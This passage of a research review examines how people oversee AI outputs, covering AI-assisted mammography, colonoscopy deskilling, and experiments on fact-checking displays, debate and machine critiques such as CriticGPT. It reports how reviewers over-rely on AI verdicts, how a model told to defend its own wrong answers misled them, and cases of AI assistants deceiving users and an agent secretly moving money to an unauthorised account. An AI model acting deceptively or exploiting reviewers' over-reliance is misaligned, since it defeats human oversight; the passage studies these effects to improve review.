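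In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores below 10, and two read those with a score of 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious places. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists could see the risk score from the start, but the marks stayed hidden until the radiologists turned them on, as they were instructed to do at the end of each reading.

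The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final figures in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The table combines them with the earlier results.

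| | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening needed 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. These results are much better than the early software's.

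The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the trial showed that AI-supported screening was not unacceptably worse for interval cancers, but it did not show that AI reduced them.

The AI group's higher sensitivity reflects 76 more cancers found at screening, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers (the rates imply about 82, compared with 93 in the standard group). The other 65 or so could include cancers that would have been found at the next screening and cancers that would never have caused harm, and some of the difference could be due to chance. Sensitivity doesn't count tumours that nobody has found yet, so missed tumours that caused no symptoms for two years don't lower the standard group's score.

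There is some evidence that the 76 extra cancers mattered. Fifty-three were invasive, and most of those were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. Each group had three low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, the type least likely to become dangerous. Results from later screening rounds would better show whether earlier detection prevented advanced disease.

### How much came from routing and how much from marks

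The reduction in readings came from routing, because only 3,800 examinations, or 7.2% of the AI group, had the high-risk score that required two readers. The trial counted readings, not minutes, so the time saved could be more or less than 44%. In Taib and colleagues' experiment, readers took a median of 25 seconds on cases without marks and 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks, according to AuntMinnie.

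Taking the second reader away from more than nine examinations in ten can't by itself explain why radiologists found more cancers. That gain must have come from some other part of the system, and there are three main candidates:

- The marks may have drawn attention to cancers that the radiologist had overlooked.
- The risk score may have made radiologists more careful with high-risk examinations.
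- Radiologists had instructions to call back women in the riskiest 1% or so unless the AI's finding was obviously false.

Hernström and colleagues meant the score to influence radiologists. They wanted a "beneficial bias", with fewer false alarms on low-risk examinations and fewer missed cancers on high-risk ones. If three-quarters of the cancers in the AI group were in the 3,800 high-risk examinations, about 8% of those examinations would contain cancer, compared with 0.2% of the rest, so a radiologist would have good reason to read them differently.

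The same influence could do harm on low-risk examinations. Wolfe, a Harvard researcher quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), notes that people miss more targets as targets become rarer. A radiologist who knows an examination has a low score may therefore be more likely to miss a cancer in it, and under MASAI's rules no second radiologist would read the examination.

Despite the instructions, the radiologists called back only 39% of the women with the highest AI scores. Without this filtering, the AI's high scores would have led to many more false alarms.

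ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, allows a rough comparison. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how its AI read the images independently of the two radiologists, who could not see its results. A high enough AI score sent a case to group discussion even if neither radiologist had noticed anything. Hernström and colleagues report increases of 4% to 5% in cancers found in this study and a similar one in Hungary, far below MASAI's 29%. They suggest that giving radiologists the scores and marks during the reading may be one reason for MASAI's larger increase.

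That is plausible, but the studies also used different software and compared different reading arrangements. Separating the effects would take a trial with at least four groups: routing alone, marks alone, both, and neither. MASAI had only the last two, and its "both" group also had the visible scores and the instructions for the riskiest cases.

### Why reader studies and outcome trials disagree

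Reader studies suggest that AI can make radiologists miss cancers, while MASAI suggests that it helps find them. Both can be true, because the overall effect depends on how often the AI fails to mark a cancer. Suppose that AI lowers readers' sensitivity by 32 percentage points on unmarked cancers, as in Taib and colleagues' experiment. If it leaves 10% of cancers unmarked, this lowers overall sensitivity by 3.2 points, which readers can offset by gaining 3.6 points on the marked cancers. If it leaves 35% unmarked, as in the experiment's test set, they need to gain about 17 points.

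The harm in practice may also be larger or smaller than the 32-point fall in that experiment. Two-thirds of the experiment's cases were cancers, compared with fewer than one in 100 in Swedish screening, and readers in a test know that their decisions won't affect a patient. These differences could make readers more or less careful.

An outcome trial measures whether patients benefit from the whole system, but can't easily show why a particular radiologist missed a particular cancer. The AI may help one radiologist find a cancer they would have missed and lead another to overlook one, but the trial's totals show only the net effect. MASAI's results therefore show that any harm from over-reliance was smaller than the benefits of the rest of the system, but don't rule out over-reliance.

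The result may also depend on the setting. MASAI used one AI system and one make of mammography machine, and only 16 radiologists read the mammograms, nearly all with more than five years' experience. The Dratsch and brain-scan reader studies suggest that less experienced readers might follow wrong advice more often.

### Loss of unaided skill

All these studies measured performance with AI available. If working with marks weakens a doctor's ability to search, the harm would also appear when the AI is switched off, and perhaps on cases it fails to mark.

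Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for such an effect in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor (the endoscopist) uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel, including adenomas, which can become cancer. AI systems can draw a box around a possible growth on the live video. Four Polish centres introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it for only some colonoscopies.

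The researchers compared 1,443 colonoscopies that experienced endoscopists did without AI. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards. The difference remained significant after adjustment for factors such as the patient's age and sex.

A before-and-after comparison can't establish that AI caused the fall in detection rate. The patients may have differed in unrecorded ways, or the endoscopists may have been busier. Even the later colonoscopies with AI had a detection rate of about 25%, below the earlier rate without it, which suggests that something besides lost skill may have changed. Three months is also a short time for an experienced endoscopist to lose a skill. The fall might instead reflect reduced effort on the days without AI.

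Pedersen, Mori and colleagues did not find the same effect in Norway (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). They followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while it was in use, and after it was removed. The table shows how often the endoscopists found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
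|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced endoscopists while they were using it. After the AI was removed, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its starting rate. Of the six experienced endoscopists, three got better and three got worse.

The Norwegian study is not an exact replication, because Budzyń and colleagues measured unaided performance while the endoscopists were still using AI on other patients, and Pedersen and colleagues measured it after the endoscopists had stopped using AI. The Norwegian team suggests that any loss of skill may fade once people stop using the system. The experienced Norwegian endoscopists may also never have lost much skill, since AI had not helped them and they may not have relied on it.

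The study can't exclude a moderate loss either. For the experienced endoscopists, the confidence interval includes a fall of about five percentage points, close to the six-point fall in Poland. The inexperienced group was gaining practice for about two years, which could have hidden a loss. Three of its seven members did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

People who learn with AI from the start may respond differently from those who begin using it later. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reviewed the records of six endoscopists. Those who had trained with AI did better in their later independent work than those who had trained without it. With so few people and no random assignment, differences in ability could easily account for the result.

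## Experiments on checking language-model statements

A radiologist checking an AI's mark can see the whole image, but someone checking a chatbot's sentence usually has only the sentence and must look elsewhere to find out whether it is true. A system can therefore help by finding evidence and leaving the conclusion to the reviewer. Several experiments have compared this kind of help with explanations and verdicts. The participants were recruited online and were not professional fact-checkers, but the experiments recorded how they did both when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

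### Earlier findings on explanations

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues noted that explanations had made people more accurate in earlier experiments, but never as accurate as the AI alone. They therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good, so that each had a chance to correct the other. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test.

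On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence did better than either, at 89%. Highlighting words to explain the answer didn't improve accuracy, which was 88%. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either, even though a person had written those for the logic questions. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people less accurate when that answer was wrong.

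None of those displays included outside evidence. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* tested outside evidence on 80 people, in five groups of 16. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them false, that other people had written to be hard to verify. The study's explanations came from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, which judged 78% of the claims correctly.

| What people saw | Correct when the explanation was right | Correct when it was wrong |
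|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

The claim-only group's accuracy in the table's second column shows how hard these claims were without help. People scored well below that level when they were given a wrong explanation. This drop isn't visible in average accuracy, which was 74% with the explanation and 73% with the passages. People were faster with the explanation, taking 1.0 minute per claim compared with 2.5 minutes with the passages.

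People who had both the explanation and the passages took 2.7 minutes, so the explanation no longer saved any time. When the explanation was wrong, they were also 11 points less accurate than people with only the passages, though the groups were too small for this difference to be strong evidence.

Showing people arguments for both sides reduced over-reliance, but it lowered their accuracy by 14 points on claims where a single explanation would have been right. They had to decide which argument was better, and the model could write a convincing argument for a false claim. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. The model correctly ranked him fifth when arguing against the claim, but repeated that he was third when arguing for it.

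### One fact-check shown in different ways

Jain and colleagues ran a larger test in which the same AI assistant checked every sentence and only the display changed. The assistant splits a sentence into factual claims, searches the web for evidence on each, selects word-for-word quotations from the results, writes its reasoning about each claim, and gives verdicts on the claims and on the whole sentence. A sentence counts as accurate only if every claim in it does.

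The 1,918 sentences came from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three raters specially trained in fact-checking judged each sentence, and Jain and colleagues treated the majority judgment as the truth.

Confidence-based routing gave people the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower. Jain and colleagues chose that threshold using the same sentences on which they then measured accuracy, which probably inflated the measured accuracy a little. But routing with any threshold in a range below 0.74 would have been more accurate than the AI alone, so the benefit didn't depend on choosing exactly 0.62.

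They then divided a pool of raters into ten groups of about 72 people. One group had no assistance, though its members could search the web. The other nine each saw a different version of the fact-check. The table shows the results for five of the groups on the 280 hard sentences.

| What raters saw | Correct overall | Correct when the AI's verdict was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
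| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and selected evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two opposing fact-checks | 64.9% | No significant change | No significant change |

Jain and colleagues give the unassisted figure as 69.3% in one caption but use 67.3% in their statistical results. Only 67.3% fits the split between right and wrong verdicts. The 45% can be calculated from the other numbers in its row.

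Evidence was the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. It made raters 8 percentage points more accurate when the AI's verdict was right and did not reduce their accuracy when the verdict was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy by almost 7 more points when the verdict was right, but lowered it by about 19 points when the verdict was wrong. Also showing the AI's confidence changed little, with raters right 84% of the time when the verdict was right.

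The evidence display may have worked because the assistant was better at searching than at judging, so its quotations could be sound even when its verdict was wrong. Selecting the evidence also seems to matter, since raters who saw only the unsorted search results took longer than any other group and did no better than raters without help. However, the difference between search results alone and search results with selected evidence was not significant.

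The advantage of evidence is less certain than it appears in the table. Jain and colleagues compared each of nine displays against no assistance, and the p-value for evidence, 0.023, would not be significant after a standard correction for that many comparisons. The evidence group's lead over the group that also saw reasoning and verdicts was not significant. The harm from reasoning and verdicts when the AI was wrong is much better established, with a p-value below 0.001.

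The part of the display that did the harm is harder to identify. A verdict alone did not significantly reduce accuracy when it was wrong, while a verdict with a confidence figure did. But among the displays that Jain and colleagues did not count as causing over-reliance, the largest estimated harm was −0.343 on the scale of their statistical model, very close to the −0.356 for the verdict with confidence. The experiment therefore can't show that a bare verdict is safe.

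### Debate, pay and time

One group saw a small debate, with one complete fact-check supporting the sentence's accuracy and another disputing it. A machine-written critique contains only the case that an output is flawed. The debate removed both the over-reliance and the benefit that a single full fact-check had produced. Raters did about as well as people with no help, whether the AI's main verdict was right or wrong.

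Jain and colleagues suspect that raters ignored much of the debate, which was twice as long as the next longest display. The researchers also had not trained the assistant to argue for a side. A better debater might help raters more, or might only become more convincing when arguing for the wrong side.

Raters took longer with every version of the fact-check than without one, perhaps because they read it in addition to doing their own research. If so, an organisation would get better decisions but spend more time on them. In the ChatGPT experiment, by contrast, people read an explanation instead of ten passages.

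In a further test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. When they worked without assistance, the bonus raised accuracy from about 61% to 67% on the sentences that the AI got wrong, but it did not significantly change accuracy across all 280 sentences. It also did not reduce over-reliance on the display with reasoning and verdicts, whereas a larger bonus did reduce over-reliance in Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiment. A person who makes the effort can solve a maze, but extra effort may help less when the difficulty is deciding which source to believe.

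The bonus experiment also retested whether evidence helped raters. Raters with evidence were right 72.4% of the time, compared with 68.9% for raters without assistance. The difference was in the same direction as before but smaller, and was not statistically significant.

### Combining routing with evidence

A review system can also pool several raters' answers on each sentence. Jain and colleagues ran the evidence display again with 264 people to collect enough ratings for a majority vote. Individual raters were right on 75.1% of the 280 hard sentences, and the majority was right on 84.5%. Combining the majority votes with the AI's verdicts on the other 1,638 sentences gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the people had no assistance and 87.7% for the AI alone.

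In a set of this size, 91.3% accuracy leaves about 167 wrong ratings, compared with about 236 for the AI alone. Roughly 125 of the 167 are on sentences that the system never showed to a person, so giving reviewers better evidence can't reduce them. Showing people more sentences wouldn't necessarily help either, because the AI was more accurate than people when its confidence was high.

Some of the two-point gain over routing without assistance may also have come from practice, because the unassisted ratings came from the first experiment, while the new one was open to everyone who had taken part since. Jain and colleagues then ran a third wave with the same pool, in which unassisted raters were right on 74.1% of the hard sentences, up from 67.3% in the second. That improvement is slightly larger than the one the evidence display had produced. Practice is the obvious explanation, although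 better raters may also have been more likely to come back.

Evidence made no significant difference to the practised raters. With routing and a majority vote, the system was right 90.5% of the time when they had evidence and 90.3% when they had none. Even without evidence, accuracy was halfway from 89.3% to 91.3%, although the third wave collected fewer ratings per sentence, which makes a majority vote less reliable.

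The full display, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered practised raters' accuracy on the hard sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. People who have learned to check sentences well can lose more accuracy by following an AI that is right only 60.5% of the time. An organisation that tested the full display on new recruits might find little average effect, and not notice when the display began to make their work worse as they gained practice.

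### Passages, explanations and whole articles

In the Google DeepMind study, raters could search the web whichever display they saw. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian research agency CSIRO, limited what reviewers could consult. They asked 162 people to check facts, such as where a study took place and what it found, that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. The task resembles building a dataset from research papers or legal documents.

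Each person judged 15 answers, of which about 70% were right. One group could open the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that a standard keyword search ranked as the best matches for the answer. The third saw an AI's explanation and could not open the article.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct decision | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
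| Correct decisions | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Workload (0 to 20) | 11.6 | 9.7 | 9.5 |
| Trust in the AI that wrote the answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

People who were given the explanation accepted nearly every right answer but also about 60% of the wrong ones. Both rates follow from the overall accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming that exactly 70% of the answers were right. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so the explanation would have looked better in a study that reported only accuracy, time and workload.

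The passages look like a good compromise, because they saved more than a quarter of the time and people caught at least as many errors as with the full article. The drawback was under-reliance, as people with the passages rejected about one right answer in six, perhaps because they preferred to reject an answer they couldn't confirm.

The groups trusted the passages, explanations and articles about equally, but trust in the AI that had written the answers was highest among people who saw explanations. Irons and colleagues suggest that these people accepted more answers and then concluded that the AI must be accurate. People's trust may therefore have followed from their own decisions, in which case it is poor evidence of how reliable the AI was.

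The type of answer also mattered. For simple answers, such as a place or a technology, the three groups were about equally accurate. For answers that drew on several parts of an article, such as a list of threats or a main finding, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with the explanation. They were also somewhat more accurate than people with the passages, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Irons and colleagues had not planned this analysis, but the result makes sense, because three paragraphs can be enough to confirm that a study took place in Scotland but may not include every threat to the bird studied.

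### How far the explanation result applies

The explanations in this experiment were especially misleading. Irons and colleagues instructed the model to justify each answer, whether it was right or wrong, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and say whether it was correct. The explanations also came from the same model as the answers, GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model that is free to download. Sometimes the model did not follow the instruction and said that an answer was wrong, and the researchers kept those explanations.

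A checker that was free to disagree would presumably have exposed more of the errors. The experiment therefore gives a poor estimate of how much harm an honest checker's explanations do. It is more informative about a system that defends its own output, especially if the reviewer believes the defence is an independent check.

The errors were artificial too. All the model's original answers were right, so Irons and colleagues asked it to invent plausible wrong ones. For an article about protecting ground-nesting birds by giving their predators other food, the right answer was that the share of nests lost to predators fell from 53% to 22%, and the wrong one was that breeding success rose by 35%. A reviewer with the article could find this error by looking for the number, but real errors often change the meaning more subtly.

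The explanation group had no access to the source article, so the experiment also can't show whether an explanation would have done less harm alongside it. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations when sources were available. In that study, 208 people looked at eight claims, each with an AI's verdict and stated certainty, and could open two source documents in the same window. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and the third saw no explanation.

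For each claim, people could use the AI's verdict or choose to do more research. The AI was wrong about half the claims. People used its wrong verdicts 39% of the time when they saw an explanation of the verdict, 32% when they saw an explanation of the AI's certainty, and 36% when they saw neither. The differences were not significant.

This is evidence that explanations don't always increase over-reliance. The explanations in this experiment included quotations from the source documents and described how each quotation affected the verdict, so a reader could compare the two. Several participants said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's reasoning this way.

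But everyone had the sources, so the experiment doesn't show that access to them prevented the harm. Participants could also easily avoid a decision by choosing more research. A reviewer at work who does this too often will fall behind, and even in this experiment people declined to use about a quarter of the correct verdicts.

Explanations reduced how much people read. People without explanations opened all the documents 83% of the time, compared with 55% to 57% in the groups that had them. Reading less did no measurable harm with eight claims and short documents, but a reviewer who regularly opens only one of two sources will miss whatever is in the other.

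Putting the documents in the same window probably made people more likely to read them. Warren and colleagues note that in earlier studies, people followed links to outside pages only 10% to 28% of the time. In their own experiment, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. The tasks differed, but a reviewer given a link still has to open the page and find the relevant passage, so many reviewers may take the link as a sign that a source exists without checking it.

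### Two candidate answers

Fact-checking may be an unusually good task for people and AI to share, because a person can look things up. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried routing and assistance on a wider range of problems: questions about long stories, graduate-level science, logic puzzles, facts that require web searches, and conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025.

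Routing helped very little. On 952 test questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer from people was right 49.9% of the time. The best routing rule reached 69.3%, or about four more correct answers than the AI alone. The study was much too small to detect a difference that small.

People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even perfect routing would have reached about 78% accuracy. The AI's confidence also poorly predicted which questions those were. On the deception tasks, the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

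Xu and colleagues then studied assistance on questions where the AI was least confident. In one design, people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Bansal and colleagues had earlier tested a similar display, which highlighted words for the two most likely answers. They also tried showing the highlights for the second answer only when the AI's confidence was low. Neither version significantly improved accuracy over showing just the AI's answer and confidence, although the highlights for the second answer seemed to make people more willing to disagree with the AI when it was unsure.

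In the new experiment, two candidate answers raised individual people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. Most of the gain was on questions the AI had answered correctly.

| | No assistance | Two candidate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% |

Xu and colleagues describe this as over-reliance, because people still adopted one of the AI's suggestions 61% of the time when its main answer was wrong. A stricter definition of over-reliance is doing worse with help than without it, and people did slightly better with help, though not significantly. Like the evidence display in Jain and colleagues' experiment, the two-answer display helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong.

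Xu and colleagues found cases in which people seemed to settle on the first suggestion without weighing the second carefully, although the second was right. The display helped most when a suggestion made checking easier, for example by giving people something specific to look for in a long story. It made results worse on some tedious problems that people working alone had solved by careful reasoning, because a wrong suggestion let people skip that reasoning.

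### Splitting a question into subtasks

In the other design, the AI broke each question into an average of nine smaller questions and answered them. When its confidence in an answer was below 0.8, it asked a person to answer that smaller question instead. The AI then combined all the answers into one. This seems an efficient use of a reviewer's time, since people answered only 20% of the smaller questions.

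AI assistance helped people when a question consisted of separate facts to look up. On questions that needed web searches, accuracy rose from 45% for unassisted people to 55% with assistance, compared with 30% for the AI alone, though the sample was only 20 questions. On long stories, accuracy rose from 37.5% to 62.5%, but people added nothing to the AI's accuracy, because it answered almost all the subtasks itself and would have scored 62.5% alone.

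On graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 8%. Sometimes the AI asked for no help because it was confident in all its intermediate answers, but it was still wrong.

The worst failure was on deception. Xu and colleagues asked whether the AI assistant in each of 17 conversations was behaving suspiciously, and none of the final answers were correct. The system had split the topic of the conversation into subtasks, instead of the question about the assistant's behaviour. One assistant posed as a tutor while trying to get the user to click a malicious link, and the system turned this conversation into ten subtasks about gardening. In another conversation, an AI agent had secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. The system produced 14 subtasks about spreadsheet columns and payment checks, then answered all of them itself.

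People who saw the whole conversations did much better on two of the three sets, and the AI alone was right about at least three-quarters of the conversations in each set. The failure therefore came from the way the system had divided the work. A reviewer who receives a misleading explanation can at least compare it with the question, but these reviewers' subtasks didn't include the important question, so they had little reason to look for deception.

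People and AI made some different errors on these tasks, so dividing the work between them better might help. In the conversations with hidden goals, people noticed social manipulation, such as an assistant steering the user towards revealing a researcher's email address, while the AI was better at noticing technical threats such as suspicious links. Routing by type of threat might therefore work where routing by confidence did not, although Xu and colleagues noticed this pattern afterwards and have not tested it.

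### Why showing less can help

Whether an explanation or verdict helps reviewers depends on how often the AI is right about the cases they see. In three of the experiments, people given an explanation or verdict did better than people given evidence when the AI was right, and worse when it was wrong. Both groups' accuracy in each situation determines how often the AI must be right for an explanation or verdict to produce more correct decisions overall than evidence does.

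| Experiment | Advantage of explanation when the AI was right | Disadvantage when it was wrong | AI accuracy needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* | 8 points | 19 points | 70% |
| Jain and colleagues | 7 points | 19 points | 74% |
| Irons and colleagues | 14 points | 40 points | 74% |

The three figures are surprisingly close, given how different the experiments were. They are still rough, because each depends on small differences between groups and on the assumption that people would follow the AI just as often if it were better or worse.

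Routing tends to leave people with cases below the break-even point. In Jain and colleagues' study, the AI's 60.5% accuracy on the hard sentences was well below that point, and people did better there when shown evidence than with the fuller displays, which included a verdict. At higher confidence, some of the fuller displays did better than evidence, but the AI working alone did better than people with any display, so people were least needed on those sentences.

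Average accuracy isn't always the right goal. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and reviewers behave as they did in Irons and colleagues' experiment. With explanations, they would let through about 30 wrong answers and reject 18 right ones. Giving them passages instead would reduce the wrong answers let through to about 10 but increase the right answers rejected to 151. Ignoring differences in review time, passages are better only if letting through a wrong answer does at least seven times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

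Showing less may have a second advantage when several people review the same output. A majority vote improves accuracy only if the reviewers make different mistakes, and a shared suggestion can lead them to make the same one. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, taking a majority vote of three people raised accuracy from 28.4% to 35.2% without assistance, but only from 38.3% to 38.5% when people saw two candidate answers. Showing the candidates therefore improved accuracy by about 10 points for individuals but only about 3 for majority votes.

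Showing only evidence seems to preserve more of these differences. When Jain and colleagues pooled the ratings of people who had seen only evidence, accuracy on the hard sentences rose from 75.1% to 84.5%. In their later wave, pooling raised the best overall accuracy by 0.8 points with evidence and by 0.2 points with the full display. Neither team set out to test whether displays make reviewers' errors more alike, but the possibility matters to any organisation that relies on a second reviewer to catch mistakes.

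An AI system that leaves out its conclusions still influences reviewers by choosing what they see. In the ChatGPT experiment, the ten passages contained all the evidence needed for only 81.5% of the claims, and people were less accurate on the rest. A system could also choose real quotations that support only one side. Reviewers can disagree with a verdict they can see, but to notice a missing passage, they need some reason to search for it or a copy of the full source.

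## Machine-written critiques and highlighted passages

A reviewer who has good evidence but no verdict from the system can still miss an error, because nothing directs them to the right place. The system can direct them by writing a critique, which argues that a particular part of an output is wrong, or by highlighting that part without giving a reason. Either can mislead reviewers by flagging things that aren't wrong, or by drawing attention away from errors it doesn't flag.

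### Critiques of summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI ran an early test of critiques on summaries of stories and articles. They trained a language model on critiques that people had written. In one example from their data, a summary says that a story takes place in a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the kingdom is in a video game.

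They then asked people to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, and others saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. People with critiques reported about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer, mainly because they had more to write.

Some of the extra flaws could have been model mistakes that people accepted. To find out, the researchers had writers produce misleading summaries, each with a hard-to-detect flaw. The writers recorded the flaw and later judged the critiques that other people submitted. The last row of the table follows from the two rows above it.

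| | Without machine critiques | With machine critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of submitted critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Invalid critiques per summary | about 0.23 | about 0.39 |

The share of valid critiques hardly changed, but people submitted more critiques, so the number of invalid ones also rose. Even with help, people missed more than half of the planted flaws.

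### Training a critic with inserted bugs

OpenAI pays contractors to rate ChatGPT's answers, and uses the ratings to train the model. If contractors overlook an error, the training can reward it. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, built a critic called CriticGPT to help contractors find errors in ChatGPT's code. Most of its training data came from the following procedure:

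1. A contractor added a subtle bug to code that ChatGPT had written, and described the bug as if they had found it during a review.
2. The contractor checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
3. The same contractor ranked three machine-written critiques of the altered code alongside their own description of the bug.
4. The researchers trained one model to predict these rankings, then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that this model scored highly.

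The inserted bugs made the critiques easier to judge. A contractor who doesn't know what is wrong with a piece of code can't easily tell whether a critique has missed something. Contractors often disagreed about which critique of unaltered code was better, but they agreed more when they knew about a particular bug. The drawback is that the inserted bugs were, on average, more serious and harder to spot than the ones models produce.

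CriticGPT and an ordinary version of ChatGPT each caught many more of the bugs inserted into code than contractors did. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code.

McAleese and colleagues also tested contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. This test used errors that ChatGPT had made on its own. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of unaided contractors 63% of the time, and preferred critiques by contractors using CriticGPT to the unaided ones 60% of the time. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) appears to use the second figure when it states that people with CriticGPT outperform people without it 60% of the time. The figure is a preference rate, so it doesn't mean that people with CriticGPT found 60% more bugs.

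Contractors working with CriticGPT often deleted its comments but seldom added their own, so their joint critiques covered serious problems only about as well as CriticGPT's did alone. The contractors did improve accuracy, as the joint critiques contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, though more than those that contractors wrote unaided.

### Flaws found and flaws invented

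One of CriticGPT's critiques contains both kinds of comment. ChatGPT had to write code that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". Its code checked whether the file's path began with those characters, so files in "/safedir2" would also have passed. CriticGPT flagged this security hole. It also criticized the code for opening files only for reading, although the task didn't mention writing to them.

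A longer critique is more likely to identify a real bug, but also more likely to invent one. McAleese and colleagues controlled this balance by generating 28 critiques of each answer and choosing the one with the highest score, which was its predicted rating plus a bonus for each passage it criticised. A larger bonus produced longer critiques. The researchers did not know what size of bonus would be best for training ChatGPT.

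The right setting depends on how much harm the errors do. Suppose a comment takes five minutes to check, and reviewers working alone would miss half the bugs that the comments identify. If an escaped bug wastes 600 minutes, a comment about a real one saves 300 minutes on average, so checking comments breaks even when only one in 60 is real. If an escaped bug wastes only ten minutes, every comment has to be real to break even. Many false alarms are therefore acceptable from a critic that looks for serious bugs, but almost none are from one that checks style.

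This calculation assumes that reviewers always recognise an invented flaw and never lose patience. The first assumption is doubtful, since more than a quarter of the critiques people submitted in Saunders and colleagues' test were invalid. Reviewers are also more likely to lose patience as false alarms become more common.

CriticGPT also reviewed answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which weren't code. Where it reported a problem, contractors who saw the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem made the answer substantially worse. In a separate check, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without seeing critiques and gave similarly low ratings to 6% of them. CriticGPT was evidently good at picking out weak answers, but its critiques may also have persuaded some contractors to be harsh.

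Better critiques don't always lead to better decisions. In another experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to choose which of two solutions to a difficult programming problem worked, without running the code. The researchers used a test suite to determine the right answer. Seeing a critique of each solution did not significantly help. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage because they had sampled many solutions to find pairs that were hard to tell apart, but generated only one critique of each solution.

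### AI comments in code review

Contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers see short, isolated pieces of code. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied a task closer to ordinary software work. They planted 48 flaws across 12 small programs and asked 29 developers, nearly all working professionals, to review some of the programs.

Developers reviewed one program without help. For another, they started from a ChatGPT review, which listed 42% of the planted flaws on average. For a third, they started from a review that listed every planted flaw. The researchers had written that review themselves but presented it as AI-generated, to find out how people would use a nearly perfect reviewer.

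| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Review naming every planted flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | Usually 100% |
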